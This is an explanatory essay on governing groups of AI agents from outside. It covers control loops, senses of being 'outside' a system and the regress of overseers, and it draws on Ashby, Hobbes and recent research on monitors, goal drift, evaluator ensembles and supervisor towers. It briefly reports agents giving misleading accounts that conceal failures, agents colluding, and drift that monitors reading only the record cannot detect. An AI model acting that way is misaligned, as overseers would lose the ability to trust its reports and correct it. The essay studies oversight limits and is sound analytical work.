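# Governing multi-agent machine systems from outside, and the regress of oversight

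## What does it mean to govern a group of machine agents from outside?

Governing a multi-agent system from outside means setting the goals of a group of interacting agents, watching what the group does and changing it when it goes wrong, without being one of the agents. The agents are now mostly software. They write code, trade, answer customers and buy supplies, and they increasingly deal with other agents as they do. Thomas Hobbes, writing about states, and the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, writing about machines, both used an old argument that whatever directs such a group must stand outside it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on the meaning of "outside" and a few other words that engineers, lawyers and philosophers use differently.

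### Agents and groups of agents

An agent is something that acts on its own to pursue a goal. The philosopher Christian List, who works on collective agents such as companies and states, gave three conditions in an interview with Franklin and Rachman (2026), *Q&A*: an agent has some representation of its surroundings, has goals, and can act on those surroundings to pursue them. Most of the agents that now worry people run on large language models, the programs behind chatbots. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes such an agent as a model plus software that runs the model through a repeated cycle. This cycle distinguishes an agent from a program that only answers a prompt. The model plans a step, acts with the tools it has, observes the result and plans again.

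Two or more agents make up a multi-agent system when each can affect what the others do or know. A simple connection is enough, such as a message, a shared calendar or a file that one agent writes and another reads. Copies of the same program count as separate agents if each runs with its own context, so a firm can create a multi-agent system by starting one program ten times and giving every copy access to the same folder.

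Groups of machine agents can show emergent behaviour, a pattern in the whole group that nobody built or told any single agent to produce. On the usual account, repeated in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), the pattern comes from interactions between parts that each follow local rules. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort the failures of such systems into three kinds. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may fight, and agents that ought to compete, as in a market, may collude. They also warn that a group can acquire goals or abilities that none of its members have. But emergent behaviour does not by itself make a group an agent. List gives the example of a crowd flowing through a public space, which has properties of its own but is not an agent, because the crowd as a whole has no goals.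 A group of machine agents can likewise do damage without any part of it aiming to.

A hypothetical manufacturing firm runs 50 purchasing agents. Each buys a certain class of parts or materials and bargains with the suppliers' agents over price, quantity and delivery dates. One manager is responsible for all 50. The business news site PYMNTS reported in *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026) that agents already negotiate supplier contracts and that companies are still working out how much authority to give them. Running 50 agents at once is probably somewhat ahead of common practice. When Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026, they found that organisations rarely connected their agents to one another on purpose, with coding tools the main exception.

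Suppose a dozen of the 50 agents need the same grade of steel, and each has the sensible instruction to buy early if the price is rising. One agent buys, which raises the price a little. The others detect the rise and buy early too, so the firm ends up bidding against itself. Every agent followed its instructions, and the log of any single agent looks fine. Language-model agents write to one another in ordinary language, which makes their exchanges readable, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out for simulated societies of agents. But the manager could read any one of those negotiations in full and still miss the problem, because it is visible only when the dozen agents' purchases are viewed together.

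The manager also sees only one side of each bargain. Reid and colleagues treat the boundaries that a multi-agent system's links cross as the central variable in governing it. An organisation can impose whatever rules it likes on links within it. Contracts or the terms of a shared platform govern links between organisations, and nothing may govern those on the open internet. The manager can therefore rewrite the instructions of her own 50 agents, but not those of her suppliers' agents.

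### The control loop

A controller is anything that senses a system's state, compares that state with a goal and acts to change it. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature of a room, compares it with a setting and turns the heating on or off. The steps must happen in that order and repeat, because each action changes the room and the next reading has to pick that up. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, trace the same loop through engineering, military doctrine and management. A standard management textbook they cite divides it into a detector, an assessor, an effector and a communications network that carries information between them. For the purchasing manager, the detector might be a daily report of prices paid and the assessor her comparison of that report with the budget. Her effector is the power to lower an agent's spending limit.

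Any of these parts can fail while the others work. A thermostat that reads the temperature once a year will not keep a room warm, even if the boiler works well, and a price report that arrives the next morning is too late to stop a scramble that took four hours.

Nothing in the loop determines where the goal comes from. Chin and colleagues therefore distinguish whoever sets the goal from the system that pursues it, and they count someone as in control only if that person can both set attainable goals and reliably reach them. With a thermostat, the two roles are clearly separate, since a person chooses 20 degrees and the device maintains that temperature. In a classroom, they overlap, because a teacher sets the aims of a lesson and is also a large part of the system that pursues them.

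### Four senses of "outside"

"Outside" has at least four senses, and an argument that proves the need for one of them may prove nothing about the rest. A teacher, for example, stands above a lesson in authority but is involved in it in every other way.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) offers a test for whether a person is outside the work, based on whether the process would produce any decision without that person's contribution. If it would not, the person is a gate and so part of the process. If the process runs by default and the person can only stop or alter it, the person is a switch and stands outside the chain of causes. A manager who must sign every contract is a gate. She is therefore a participant, which means that she does part of the system's work and that she and the agents affect each other. If contracts went ahead without her signature unless she vetoed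 them, she would be a switch.

Whether a group of machine agents is governed from outside depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) presents the same automated production line in two ways. In the first, a human inspector checks the line's products from outside. In the second, the inspector is a station within a larger system of people and machines. The inspector does the same work in both. The paper treats the choice between them as a management decision with practical effects, because it affects how the firm documents and runs the line.

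A person can be outside the system's influence, meaning that dealing with it does not change how she thinks or what she can do. This is hard to arrange. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an automated warning system in an intensive care unit. The alerts go out without her, so she is outside the work. Over months, though, she absorbs the system's way of representing risk, and even when she overrules it, she reasons partly in its terms. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) go further in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities needed to oversee them.

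Being outside also depends on information. Someone who knows only what the agents have logged and summarised is inside for this purpose, even if she sits far away. To be outside, she needs reference information, which is trusted information from another source that she can use to judge the agents' conduct. Examples are a warehouse count of what the lorries delivered or a telephone call to a supplier. This is a practical need, because Mitchell and colleagues point to research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures.

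Finally, a person can have the authority to set or revise the system's goals, which makes them its principal. The purchasing manager may be a principal, or the firm's directors may set the savings target and leave her to make sure the agents meet it.

A person can be outside in some of these senses but not others. The clerk who unloads the steel is inside the work but has information that the agents' record lacks. An auditor from another firm who has the suppliers' invoices is outside the work and the agents' record, and largely outside their influence, but cannot change any instructions. The manager may sign the contracts above a certain sum and let the rest through. She then takes part only in the large purchases, though she has authority over all of them. If she reads nothing but the agents' summaries, she is as much inside the record as they are.

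### Control, oversight and the loop

Manheim and Homewood distinguish between control and oversight, either of which a person can exercise from outside the system. Control is operational. It takes place before or during the system's operation and is meant to prevent failures. Oversight takes place after the fact, or at the level of policy, and is meant to find failures, repair them and give people reasons to avoid the next one. For example, a spending cap on each purchasing agent and a veto over a contract that has not yet taken effect are both forms of control. A quarterly review of the contracts, with someone answerable for what it finds, is a form of oversight.

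Oversight and control overlap. An alarm that flags odd buying patterns is oversight meant to prevent harm, and Manheim and Homewood note that this kind of oversight needs control behind it. If the manager spots the steel scramble at noon but has no means of pausing the agents, she can't stop it. Baum and Laux use the words differently, reserving "human oversight" for a person who is prepared and positioned to step in while the system runs. Manheim and Homewood would classify that intervention as control. Their division is more useful for the purchasing firm than Baum and Laux's, because directing 50 agents and answering for them are different jobs, and a firm can do one well and the other badly.

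A related vocabulary places people in, on or out of "the loop". *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a study of how programmers set up software agents to work through repeated cycles, defines all three. With a human in the loop, a person approves every consequential action before it runs. With a human on the loop, a person watches alerts or a dashboard and intervenes in exceptional cases. With a human out of the loop, the agent acts alone with occasional guidance. In the public collection of set-ups that the study examines, 36 percent include human approval, mostly for actions that are destructive or financial, or that reach live or outside systems.

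Being in the loop leaves the manager little time to review each contract, though it sounds like the safest of the three. If each of the 50 agents strikes 20 deals a day, she has 1,000 approvals to give, and an eight-hour day allows just under 29 seconds for each. Mitchell and colleagues describe the likely result as approval fatigue, in which people keep approving but stop paying attention. A manager in that state no longer oversees the agents, although she is still a gate in Baum and Laux's sense because no contract goes through without her.

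When the manager is on the loop, what she can affect depends on timing. Baum and Laux distinguish real-time monitoring, which can stop the current deal, from periodic review, which can only improve later ones. They add a form of oversight that works in advance, in which a person sets limits on what the system may do, watches how it behaves and revises the limits. In their example, nobody can intervene in a self-driving car's emergency stop, but a person can adjust beforehand how readily the car brakes. A rule that no more than three agents may bid for the same material at once would work the same way. The manager would have to think of the rule beforehand, but it would then hold whether or not she was at her desk.

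### Infinite regress

Once a firm puts a manager over its 50 agents, somebody will ask who checks the manager, and then who checks that person. This can lead to an infinite regress, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* defines as a series with a first member but no last, in which each member leads to or generates the next. The regress of oversight is the series that results if every overseer needs an overseer.

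A regress can be harmless. Every natural number has a successor, and hardly anyone objects that the series never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with a case in which Anne borrows a bag of sugar from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi, and so on forever. Anne ends up with sugar, although no one in the series ends up with less. Each lender only passes on what the next one supplied, so the series never explains where the sugar came from. Some philosophers dispute even this. Ricki Bliss argues that when each thing in a chain owes its existence to the next, every member has an explanation and only the existence of the whole series lacks one.

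Whether a chain of overseers needs a final overseer depends on what each one gets from the one above. Suppose a manager's approval is worth something only because a director has vouched for her, and the director's word is worth something only because someone else has vouched for the director. Then the chain needs someone whose word can be trusted without anyone vouching for it. But if the manager catches overcharging by comparing invoices with the warehouse count, her check works whether or not anybody checks her, though a second reviewer may well improve it. Human oversight also differs from the numbers, which go on forever, because firms have a limited number of people and so any actual chain ends with someone who has no overseer.

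The manager of the 50 agents still faces two questions. Must she stand outside the system, and if so, in which of the four senses? Can she govern it usefully from there, given that people who stop taking part in a system may also stop understanding it?

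## Why would a controller have to stand outside what it controls?

Arguments that a controller must stand outside the system it controls have come from cybernetics, political philosophy and, most recently, research on AI agents. Each supposes that a system directs or judges itself, then finds that the system lacks something it could only get from outside. Ashby thought it lacked a cause that could change its rule, Hobbes thought it lacked a judge with the last word, and a research group in Shenzhen argued in 2026 that it lacks evidence. The manager of the 50 purchasing agents could supply any one of these without the others, so it matters which argument she relies on.

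### Ashby and the rule that cannot change itself

Ashby (1962), in *Principles of the self-organizing system*, denied that a machine or an organism can change its own organisation. He meant something exact by the word. A system's organisation is the rule that takes each of its states to the next, where a state is a full description of the system at one moment. The statistician Cosma Shalizi summarises the reasoning in a notebook entry, *W. Ross Ashby, 1903–1972* (2025), and in numbered form it runs like this:

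1. A system's organisation is the rule *f* that takes each state to the next.
2. If *f* seems to vary with the state, the system had a different rule from the one first supposed, and that rule has not varied.
3. A real change of rule must therefore come from something other than the system's own state, which means an outside input.
4. Redraw the system to include the source of that input, and the larger system again has a single fixed rule, to which steps 2 and 3 apply.
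5. So no system changes its own organisation.

For example, suppose a purchasing agent has only two states, waiting and buying, and would alternate between them under rule *f*. Someone reports that the agent changes its own rule. It follows *f* when it is waiting, but when it is buying it follows another rule, *g*, under which it stays in the same state. The agent therefore goes from waiting to buying and then keeps buying. Those two transitions make up a complete rule, *h*, which the agent has followed from the start. The rule only seemed to change because *h* was described in two pieces.

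For the rule really to change, the agent needs something like a switch that its own state does not control. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, called a device with such a switch a machine with input. The agent follows *f* and alternates when the switch is off, and follows *h* and keeps buying when it is on. If the manager turns the switch on, she, rather than the agent, changes the agent's organisation.

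If there is no manager and the switch comes on by itself once the agent has bought something, the switch is part of the system. A full description then has to include the switch's setting, so there are four states instead of two, even though the machine looks as if it is reorganising itself.

| State now | Next state |
|---|---|
| Waiting, switch off | Buying, switch off |
| Buying, switch off | Waiting, switch on |
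| Waiting, switch on | Buying, switch on |
| Buying, switch on | Buying, switch on |

Someone who cannot see the switch observes the agent wait, buy, wait, and then buy three times in a row. The rule seems to have changed halfway, because the first purchase led to waiting and the later ones led to more buying. Someone who can see the switch finds a single rule with four lines that never changes. Changing one of those lines, for instance so that the switch goes off again overnight, requires another input. If that input is a second on-off switch and it also becomes part of the system, the system has eight states and still one fixed rule. The same reasoning applies to a machine that moves at random, except that it has a fixed table of probabilities instead of a fixed next state.

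The reasoning is valid, but its conclusion depends mostly on the definition in the first step. Shalizi doubts that most people mean this by self-organisation. If a chess program learns from its games using the same procedure throughout, its organisation never changes by Ashby's definition, even if it begins by losing every game and ends by winning them all. The purchasing manager wants to know whether her agents could notice that they are bidding against each other for steel and stop without her. A group with one fixed rule might well do that, if the rule includes a response to such bidding.

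Ashby's own adaptive machine, the homeostat, worked in roughly this way. According to Jeffrey Goldstein's introduction to Ashby's paper, the homeostat had to keep a few essential variables within safe limits. When a change in its surroundings pushed them outside those limits, a higher level of the machine randomly reset the connections of the lower level. If the new connections worked, the homeostat survived; otherwise it expired. The higher level is outside the lower one, as the argument requires, but both are inside the homeostat. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Self-Organizing System*, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and Ashby himself drew a wider boundary around 1960, treating an organism and its environment together as one self-organising system. On the 1962 definition, even that larger system has one fixed rule, and only the organism within it changes.

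The outside controller need not be a different person either. Berrisford (2017), in *More on self-organisation varieties*, reads Ashby as requiring a separate process for changing a system's rules, and illustrates it with two tennis players. They cannot change the rules by playing, but they can stop, agree on a new rule and start again. While they are agreeing, they are outside the match. Fishermen who share a fishing ground do the same when they stop fishing to settle how to use it. The purchasing agents could in principle stop bidding and decide which of them buys the steel.

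To choose well, they would still need a standard for judging one arrangement better than another. Ashby thought selection could happen without a selector. In a passage that Principia Cybernetica Web reproduces, he wrote that "every machine, as it goes to equilibrium, performs the corresponding act of selection". Shalizi considers a similar statement of Ashby's too strong, because some chaotic systems never settle. Even where the claim holds, the equilibrium may be a bad one for the manager. The dozen agents that need steel may settle into a stable pattern in which all of them overpay.

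Whether a system has become more orderly depends partly on how an observer describes it. Gershenson and Heylighen (2003), in *When Can we Call a System Self-organizing?*, show this with entropy, H = −Σ P log P, which measures uncertainty about a system's state. The sum runs over the states, P is each state's probability, and lower entropy counts as more order. Their system has four detailed states, a1, a2, b1 and b2, whose probabilities change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.4 to 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. Entropy rises from 1.72 to 1.97, so the system has become less orderly. An observer who groups the two *a* states together and the two *b* states together sees the same change as a shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.6. Entropy then falls from 1 to 0.97, so the system has become slightly more orderly. If the observer instead groups a1 with b1 and a2 with b2, entropy rises from 0.72 to 1.

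Somebody therefore has to choose the description and the purpose before "better organised" means anything, and recent agent software fits this reading of Ashby fairly well. *Dalek* (2026) describes an agent machine that rewrites its own parts, rebuilds itself after damage and produces offspring that can also reproduce. In every experiment, tasks, specifications or diagnoses from outside the machine's boundary determined what to change, what to repair and whether the result was wanted. The machine contained the means of change but not the standard for judging the change, a distinction that the word "self-organising" obscures. This is only one design, so it doesn't prove anything about what a machine could do.

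### Hobbes and the judge above the judge

If the standard comes from outside, somebody has to have the authority to set it, and that was Hobbes's subject. Hobbes (1651), in *Leviathan*, was writing about kings and parliaments, two years after the English had tried and executed Charles I. Chapter 29 goes through the opinions that he thought would destroy a commonwealth. One of them is that the sovereign, the person or assembly with supreme power, is subject to the laws that the sovereign makes. His reply has the following steps:

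1. To put the laws above the sovereign is to put a judge above him, with a power to punish him.
2. Whoever can judge and punish the sovereign is in fact a new sovereign.
3. By the same reasoning the new sovereign needs a judge, who becomes a third, "and so continually without end".
4. A commonwealth with no last judge falls apart.
5. So the sovereign is not subject to the civil laws.

Unlike the endless series of natural numbers, this regress is harmful, because a ruling that someone else can always reverse settles nothing. Hobbes discusses a related case in Chapter 18 of *Leviathan*, where a subject accuses the sovereign of breaking an agreement with the people. If no judge stands over both, he writes, they are back to fighting.

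Hobbes used the regress to show that the highest authority has no overseer on earth, so his argument counts against the claim that every controller needs one. He did hold sovereigns subject to the laws of nature, which he regarded as God's. At the purchasing firm, his reasoning allows a manager over the 50 agents and a director over the manager, and it ends with a person whom nobody may overrule. That person stands outside the system only in authority. A king fights wars, collects taxes and learns most of what he knows from his ministers, so he may take part in everything he governs and know nothing that he didn't learn from within the system.

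The argument depends mostly on its second step, which is doubtful. A court that can fine a company for fixing prices does not run the company. Later constitutional writers answered Hobbes that several bodies might each hold a limited power over the others. The steps also require less of the sovereign than Hobbes wanted. They require only a final decision, which need not be wise or come from any particular source. A coin toss that everyone had to accept would stop the regress as well as a king would.

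### Li and colleagues: two histories with one record

Hobbes took for granted that a judge could find out what the ruler had done. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, consider cases in which a system's own record cannot settle this. They ask when a monitor can tell whether an AI system has drifted, meaning that the goal it actually pursues has departed from the standard its principal set. The record covers every input, internal state, output and log that the system can read. Their Proposition 1 goes as follows:

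1. A monitor's verdict depends only on the record it reads.
2. Two runs of the system are possible that leave exactly the same record, although the system kept to its goal in one and drifted in the other.
3. The monitor gives both runs the same verdict, so it is wrong about one of them.
4. Further monitors that read the same record have the same evidence, and combining them does not help.
5. Judging both runs correctly therefore takes information from outside the record.

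Let σ be the record, and let E and E′ be two states of the world around the system such that the runs (σ, E) and (σ, E′) should get opposite verdicts. A monitor M that reads only σ must return the same verdict, M(σ), for both, so it gets at least one wrong. The proof assumes nothing else about the monitor, not even that it is a computer program, so the same limit applies to a manager who reads only her agents' logs.

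For example, someone who checks a scientific paper by reading only that paper can't tell whether a citation refers to a real work or one that a language model invented, because the text could be the same either way. Someone has to search the literature. Li and colleagues cite an audit that found that about one biomedical paper in 277 early in 2026 cited a work that does not exist. They also mention a report by the consultancy Deloitte for the Australian government that contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The error came to light after a university researcher alerted the press. The researcher had outside information but no authority over Deloitte, while the officials who had that authority had not caught the error.

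An agent's actions can be ambiguous in the same way. Li and colleagues imagine a coding agent that has to update a service it can reach only through an alias, a name that another part of the network translates into an address. If the alias secretly points to a different service, the agent's instructions, code and replies may all look exactly as they would if it had updated the right one. Similarly, if the supplier's agent confirms delivery of the purchasing firm's order for 40 tonnes of steel, the log looks the same whether or not the steel arrived.

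The argument depends on its second step, which is not always true. Li and colleagues accept that one has to establish it for each deployment, and that a goal set from outside does not by itself create such a pair of runs. If the task is to produce a formally correct proof or add up an invoice, the record contains everything a checker needs. People may still have to check beforehand that the specification matches what they want, but nobody needs to supply new facts while the system runs.

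Proposition 1 also applies only to monitors that never miss a drift and never raise a false alarm. It does not rule out monitors that are usually right, though some of these would be of little use. On the audit's figures, an inspector who passed every biomedical paper without opening it would be correct 99.6 percent of the time (276 papers in 277) but would catch none of the false citations. Li and colleagues allow that statistical monitoring can give useful guarantees for narrower kinds of drift. But measuring how well it works requires a sample of cases with trustworthy labels, which again come from outside the record.

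As with Ashby's switch, moving the boundary moves the difficulty. If the citing system has a search tool, its search results become part of its record. The original pair of runs can then be told apart, because a search for the invented paper finds nothing. But if somebody might have filled the database with false entries, there is a new pair of runs, one with an accurate database and the other with a corrupted one. Li and colleagues state that extra information Z is enough if and only if no two possible runs share both the record and Z but need different verdicts. Whether Z meets that condition depends on which runs count as possible, and somebody has to decide that in advance. The manager who sends a clerk to count the steel is assuming that the clerk and the supplier are not in league. The chain of evidence ends at that assumption, and sending a second clerk would give the manager more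 reason to trust it.

### Beer and the language above

In *Brain of the Firm* (Beer, 1972), the British management consultant and cyberneticist Stafford Beer modelled a company on the human nervous system. He held that a control system needs a metalanguage, a language above the one it works in, because some questions about the system cannot be answered in that working language.

This is plainly true of some systems. Suppose the purchasing agents could communicate only about materials, quantities, prices and dates. They could report that steel costs three percent more than yesterday, but they would have no way to say that 12 of them were bidding against each other. Somebody with words for agents and rivalry would have to notice that.

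Beer appealed to Kurt Gödel to extend the claim to control systems generally. As Li and colleagues state Gödel's result, any consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and whose rules a machine could list, leaves some true statements unprovable, including the statement that the system is consistent. The theorem is about formal systems that can prove things in arithmetic, and a firm's control system need not be one. The manager's question about steel prices is a factual question that her agents lack the data to answer, and nobody has shown that it corresponds to an unprovable statement.

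Gödel's theorem also fits the idea of a missing language badly, because the system can state its own consistency in its own symbols but cannot prove it. A theorem that Alfred Tarski published in the 1930s is closer to Beer's meaning. It shows that a sufficiently rich formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences, so the definition has to come from a stronger language.

Going up a level does not remove the problem. Alan Turing studied what happens if one adds the missing statement of consistency as a new axiom. The resulting stronger system can prove the original system's consistency but not its own, so one adds another axiom, and so on. Li and colleagues explain that if one chooses the steps well, every true statement of a basic kind, such as the claim that some checkable property holds of all natural numbers, becomes provable at some stage. Adding each axiom is mechanical, but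 no machine can always recognise which ways of continuing the series past all the finite stages are valid. Turing used the word "intuition" for the ability to do that.

Logic gives Beer about this much support, which is less than he needed. No machine always recognises a valid continuation, but it doesn't follow that people do. Li and colleagues discuss Gödel and Turing as background, but Proposition 1 rests only on the fact that the same input yields the same output. What remains of Beer's claim is sensible design advice, which is to make sure that someone has the vocabulary to describe the whole. This may be the easiest gap to fill with agents built on language models, because the ordinary language they use has words for talking about the conversation itself. One of the 50 could raise the matter of the steel if it could see the others' purchases.

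### A machine could be the outsider

Suppose the firm sets up an auditing program, separate from the 50 agents. It has access to the warehouse count and the suppliers' invoices, which give it evidence that the agents' record lacks, and its vocabulary covers the whole group. It can change the agents' instructions, and for Ashby's purposes it is an outside input. Company policy makes its decisions final, including those on contracts. Under every argument so far, this program would qualify as the controller, although it is software. But if we draw the boundary around the agents and the program together, the same arguments would require a controller outside that larger system.

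As their title suggests, Li and colleagues also conclude that human judgement is a requirement nobody can remove, but they use a different argument. They consider only AI systems that serve human purposes, and they allow only a person or an institution to be the principal. Under these assumptions, the authority behind any standard ultimately comes from people, almost by definition. There are good moral and legal reasons to accept the assumptions. For example, a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice about a fare, although the airline tried to blame the chatbot. But these reasons concern who ought to be in charge, and would apply equally if the system's own record settled every question of fact.

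Being outside a system also doesn't guarantee that a controller can control it. A controller that sees the agents clearly but can only trigger an emergency stop may have too few responses for what goes wrong. Ashby's law of requisite variety describes this limit. In addition, no verifying program, inside or outside the system, can always tell in advance whether a system will keep its assigned goal. Li and colleagues prove this by imagining a system that pursues its assigned goal while running another program in the background, one step at a time, and switches to a different goal if that program finishes. The system keeps its original goal permanently only if the background program runs forever. A procedure that could always predict which such systems will keep their goals could therefore tell which programs finish, and Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

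Moving the verifiers outside the system does not help, because any collection of programs, together with rules for combining their verdicts, amounts to a single program wherever it runs. The result applies only to a verifier that must always answer yes or no about an unending future. Over any fixed period, one can simulate such a system and see what it does. The proof also does not cover a verifier that may decline to answer, or a controller that steps in and changes what happens next. The firm's auditing program might be able to verify the agents' conduct until Friday, but it would then have to check again.

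## Does adding an overseer end the regress or move it up a level?

The firm's auditing program needs checking too, since it may contain a fault or go wrong after an update. A second program could audit the first, but how much that helps depends on what the first one lacks. An overseer may lack the right to decide, the facts to judge by, or the skill to judge well, and asking who checks the checker leads to a different regress in each case.

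### Authority, evidence and competence

The regress of authority concerns who may decide. If the auditing program may freeze a contract, someone gave it that power, and someone else gave that person theirs. As in Hobbes's argument, a human with the last word ends this regress, and the directors can give the manager that position by making her rulings on frozen contracts final. (Who oversees the directors is a separate matter.)

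A right to decide does little good if nobody uses it properly. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, separates the formal right to refuse or replace an output from the quality of the review behind it. Review can be substantive, with someone questioning the evidence and the reasoning, or merely ceremonial. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that agents act faster and in greater volume than the person legally responsible for them can supervise. The law can hold the purchasing manager answerable for 1,000 contracts a day even if she can't read them all. The paper also points out that AI monitors carry the same risks as the agents they watch.

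The regress of evidence concerns what a judgement rests on. Li and colleagues showed that monitors who all read the same record share its gaps, and Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove something similar for panels of AI judges that score answers. If every judge gives an answer two points more than it deserves, the scores are the same as if the answer were two points better and the judges were accurate. No one can tell from the scores which is true, and the judges' agreement doesn't help, because an error they all share produces no disagreement.

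A human who reads only the panel's scores can't tell whether the whole panel shares an error. She needs a separate measure of quality, and one stronger judge is not enough, because its random errors look exactly like an error shared by the panel. Afrin and Shihab show that two separate measures can tell these apart if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. They recommend measures that work in different ways, such as an exact test and a judge from outside the panel. A human at the top therefore ends the regress of evidence only if she brings such measures, and she still has to assume that they don't err together.

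Logic can sometimes replace outside facts in checking an overseer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of AI overseers judge claims together with their opposites, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. An overseer that accepts both has made a mistake, which is clear even without knowing any arithmetic. The rate at which both overseers accept both claims is therefore a guaranteed minimum for the errors they share. After correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the shared errors in their written answers. It missed cases where both overseers accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, because those verdicts are as consistent as correct ones.

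The regress of competence concerns whether the judge is good enough. Putting a human at the top does not end it, partly because people tire. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose attention falls as cases pile up, and finds that sending the reviewer every case lets more danger through than sending a selection. This result comes from assuming that the reviewer tires, not from measuring real people, but it fits the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe.

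However, better oversight does not always require a cleverer overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested whether nine language models could notice, in a monitoring task, that a value was of the wrong kind for the field requested. A 20-line program did this perfectly, but the models averaged about 61 percent, where guessing would give 50. The more capable models did not do noticeably better, although nine models are too few to reveal a small difference. When the researchers added one sentence saying what to compare, the models got almost everything right. A person can write a sentence like that without being able to do the monitoring herself. People can also get help from the systems they oversee. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that people working with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than either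 the people or the assistant did alone.

### A tower of general supervisors

Suppose the firm builds the tower anyway, with each program auditing the one below. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no tower of this sort can guarantee that the system at the bottom will stay safe. He considers general systems, meaning those that can carry out any computation and can rewrite themselves. His Theorem 8, with the remarks that support it, runs as follows:

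1. A supervisor that inspects only a fixed part of a system's behaviour can miss a violation in the rest.
2. A supervisor able to audit a general system fully must therefore be general too.
3. No algorithm can tell, for every general system, whether its next rewrite will preserve a given safety property.
4. The supervisor is itself such a system, so no algorithm can guarantee that it will go on supervising correctly.
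5. A supervisor placed above it is also general, and step 4 applies to that one as well.
6. A finite tower therefore has an uncertified supervisor at the top, on which every certificate below depends, and an endless tower has no certified level at all.

Step 3 rests on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that any AI overseer weak enough for someone to certify is too weak to detect every violation.

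The proof of step 3 shows that no algorithm can always tell whether a system's safety status will stay the same, but it has a gap because it allows the present status to be unknown. In the paper's example, the safety property is that a program answers every input, and each rewrite leaves a program that answers at most one input. Anyone who knew that the program had this property today could be certain that a rewrite would remove it. Li and colleagues' proof about systems that may switch goals fills the gap, because it holds even if an inspector knows that such a system is keeping to its goal now.

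Even with that repair, the theorem rules out less than it seems to. It concerns a method that works for every program, but the firm has only one auditing program and may be able to prove what it needs about that one. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can settle whether any fixed, finite system is safe, although the search may take impossibly long. The theorem also assumes that the supervisors rewrite themselves, which the firm can forbid. When the program needs an update, the firm can pause purchasing until someone has checked the new version.

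Step 2 is also open to doubt, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The firm could require each agent to attach a proof that its action is within the rules, and a small, fixed program could check the proofs. Gumbau Mezquita lists this method among the practical ways of containing an AI system. Under this method, the agents can't take safe actions whose proofs are too complex for the checker.

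The firm may also accept high probability instead of certainty. Gumbau Mezquita replies that a system can pass every test and still fail constantly, and he constructs an example. At each stage, his system handles every case in the current test set correctly and every other case wrongly. When the test set grows, the system changes to match. This works only because the tests follow a schedule set in advance. If an inspector draws 300 cases at random from the firm's real contracts once the system can no longer change, a system that mishandles one contract in 100 has only about a 5 percent chance of handling them all correctly (0.99^300). Such a test can still miss very rare failures, and someone has to repeat it after every change to the system.

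*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses probability in a similar way to let a person judge a more capable AI system. The person accepts an answer only if it passes a series of checks, each with a limited chance of passing a false claim. If that chance is at most one half and the checks are independent, a false claim passes all ten of ten checks less than once in 1,000 tries. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) develops formal guarantees for deployed agents that take many steps in sequence. None of these methods requires a supervisor as general as the system.

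### What an overseer can tell apart

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, reaches the regress without using undecidability. Every evaluator partitions the things it might meet into groups whose members it can't tell apart. Any conclusion it draws from what it perceives must be the same for every member of a group. In Mahran's example, a problem has 20 worked solutions, two for each final answer from 0 to 9, one with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. A judge who reads only the final answers can't tell the two solutions in each pair apart, and so can't certify that any solution's reasoning is valid, however long and careful the marking scheme.

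To certify that the judge draws enough distinctions, someone else has to draw finer ones, and the same question then arises about that person. The regress is finite, because each new evaluator must sort the 20 solutions into at least one more group than the last, so by the tenth evaluator after the judge at the latest, one of them tells all 20 apart. Mahran argues that the regress is still ungrounded, because nobody lower down can establish that the evaluator at the top is good enough. They can discover that a supervisor misses distinctions they draw, but they can confirm that it draws finer ones only if it chooses to show them, and even then they don't learn whether its answers on those finer cases are right.

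This applies to a human at the top as much as to a machine. But a judgement can be well supported even if no further overseer checks it, just as the manager's comparison of invoices with the warehouse count works even if nobody checks her.

In Mahran's theory, another monitor also helps exactly when it separates at least two cases that all the existing monitors treat as the same. A second judge of final answers would add nothing. A judge who reads only the reasoning sorts solutions into just two groups, valid and flawed, and is far cruder than the first judge, yet together the two can tell all 20 solutions apart. The extra overseer therefore doesn't have to rank above the others or be more capable. The clerk who unloads the lorries may know nothing about contracts and still be more useful to the firm than a second program that reads the agents' logs. The condition is strict, since it leaves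 out what the firm might gain by averaging several unreliable opinions about the same distinction.

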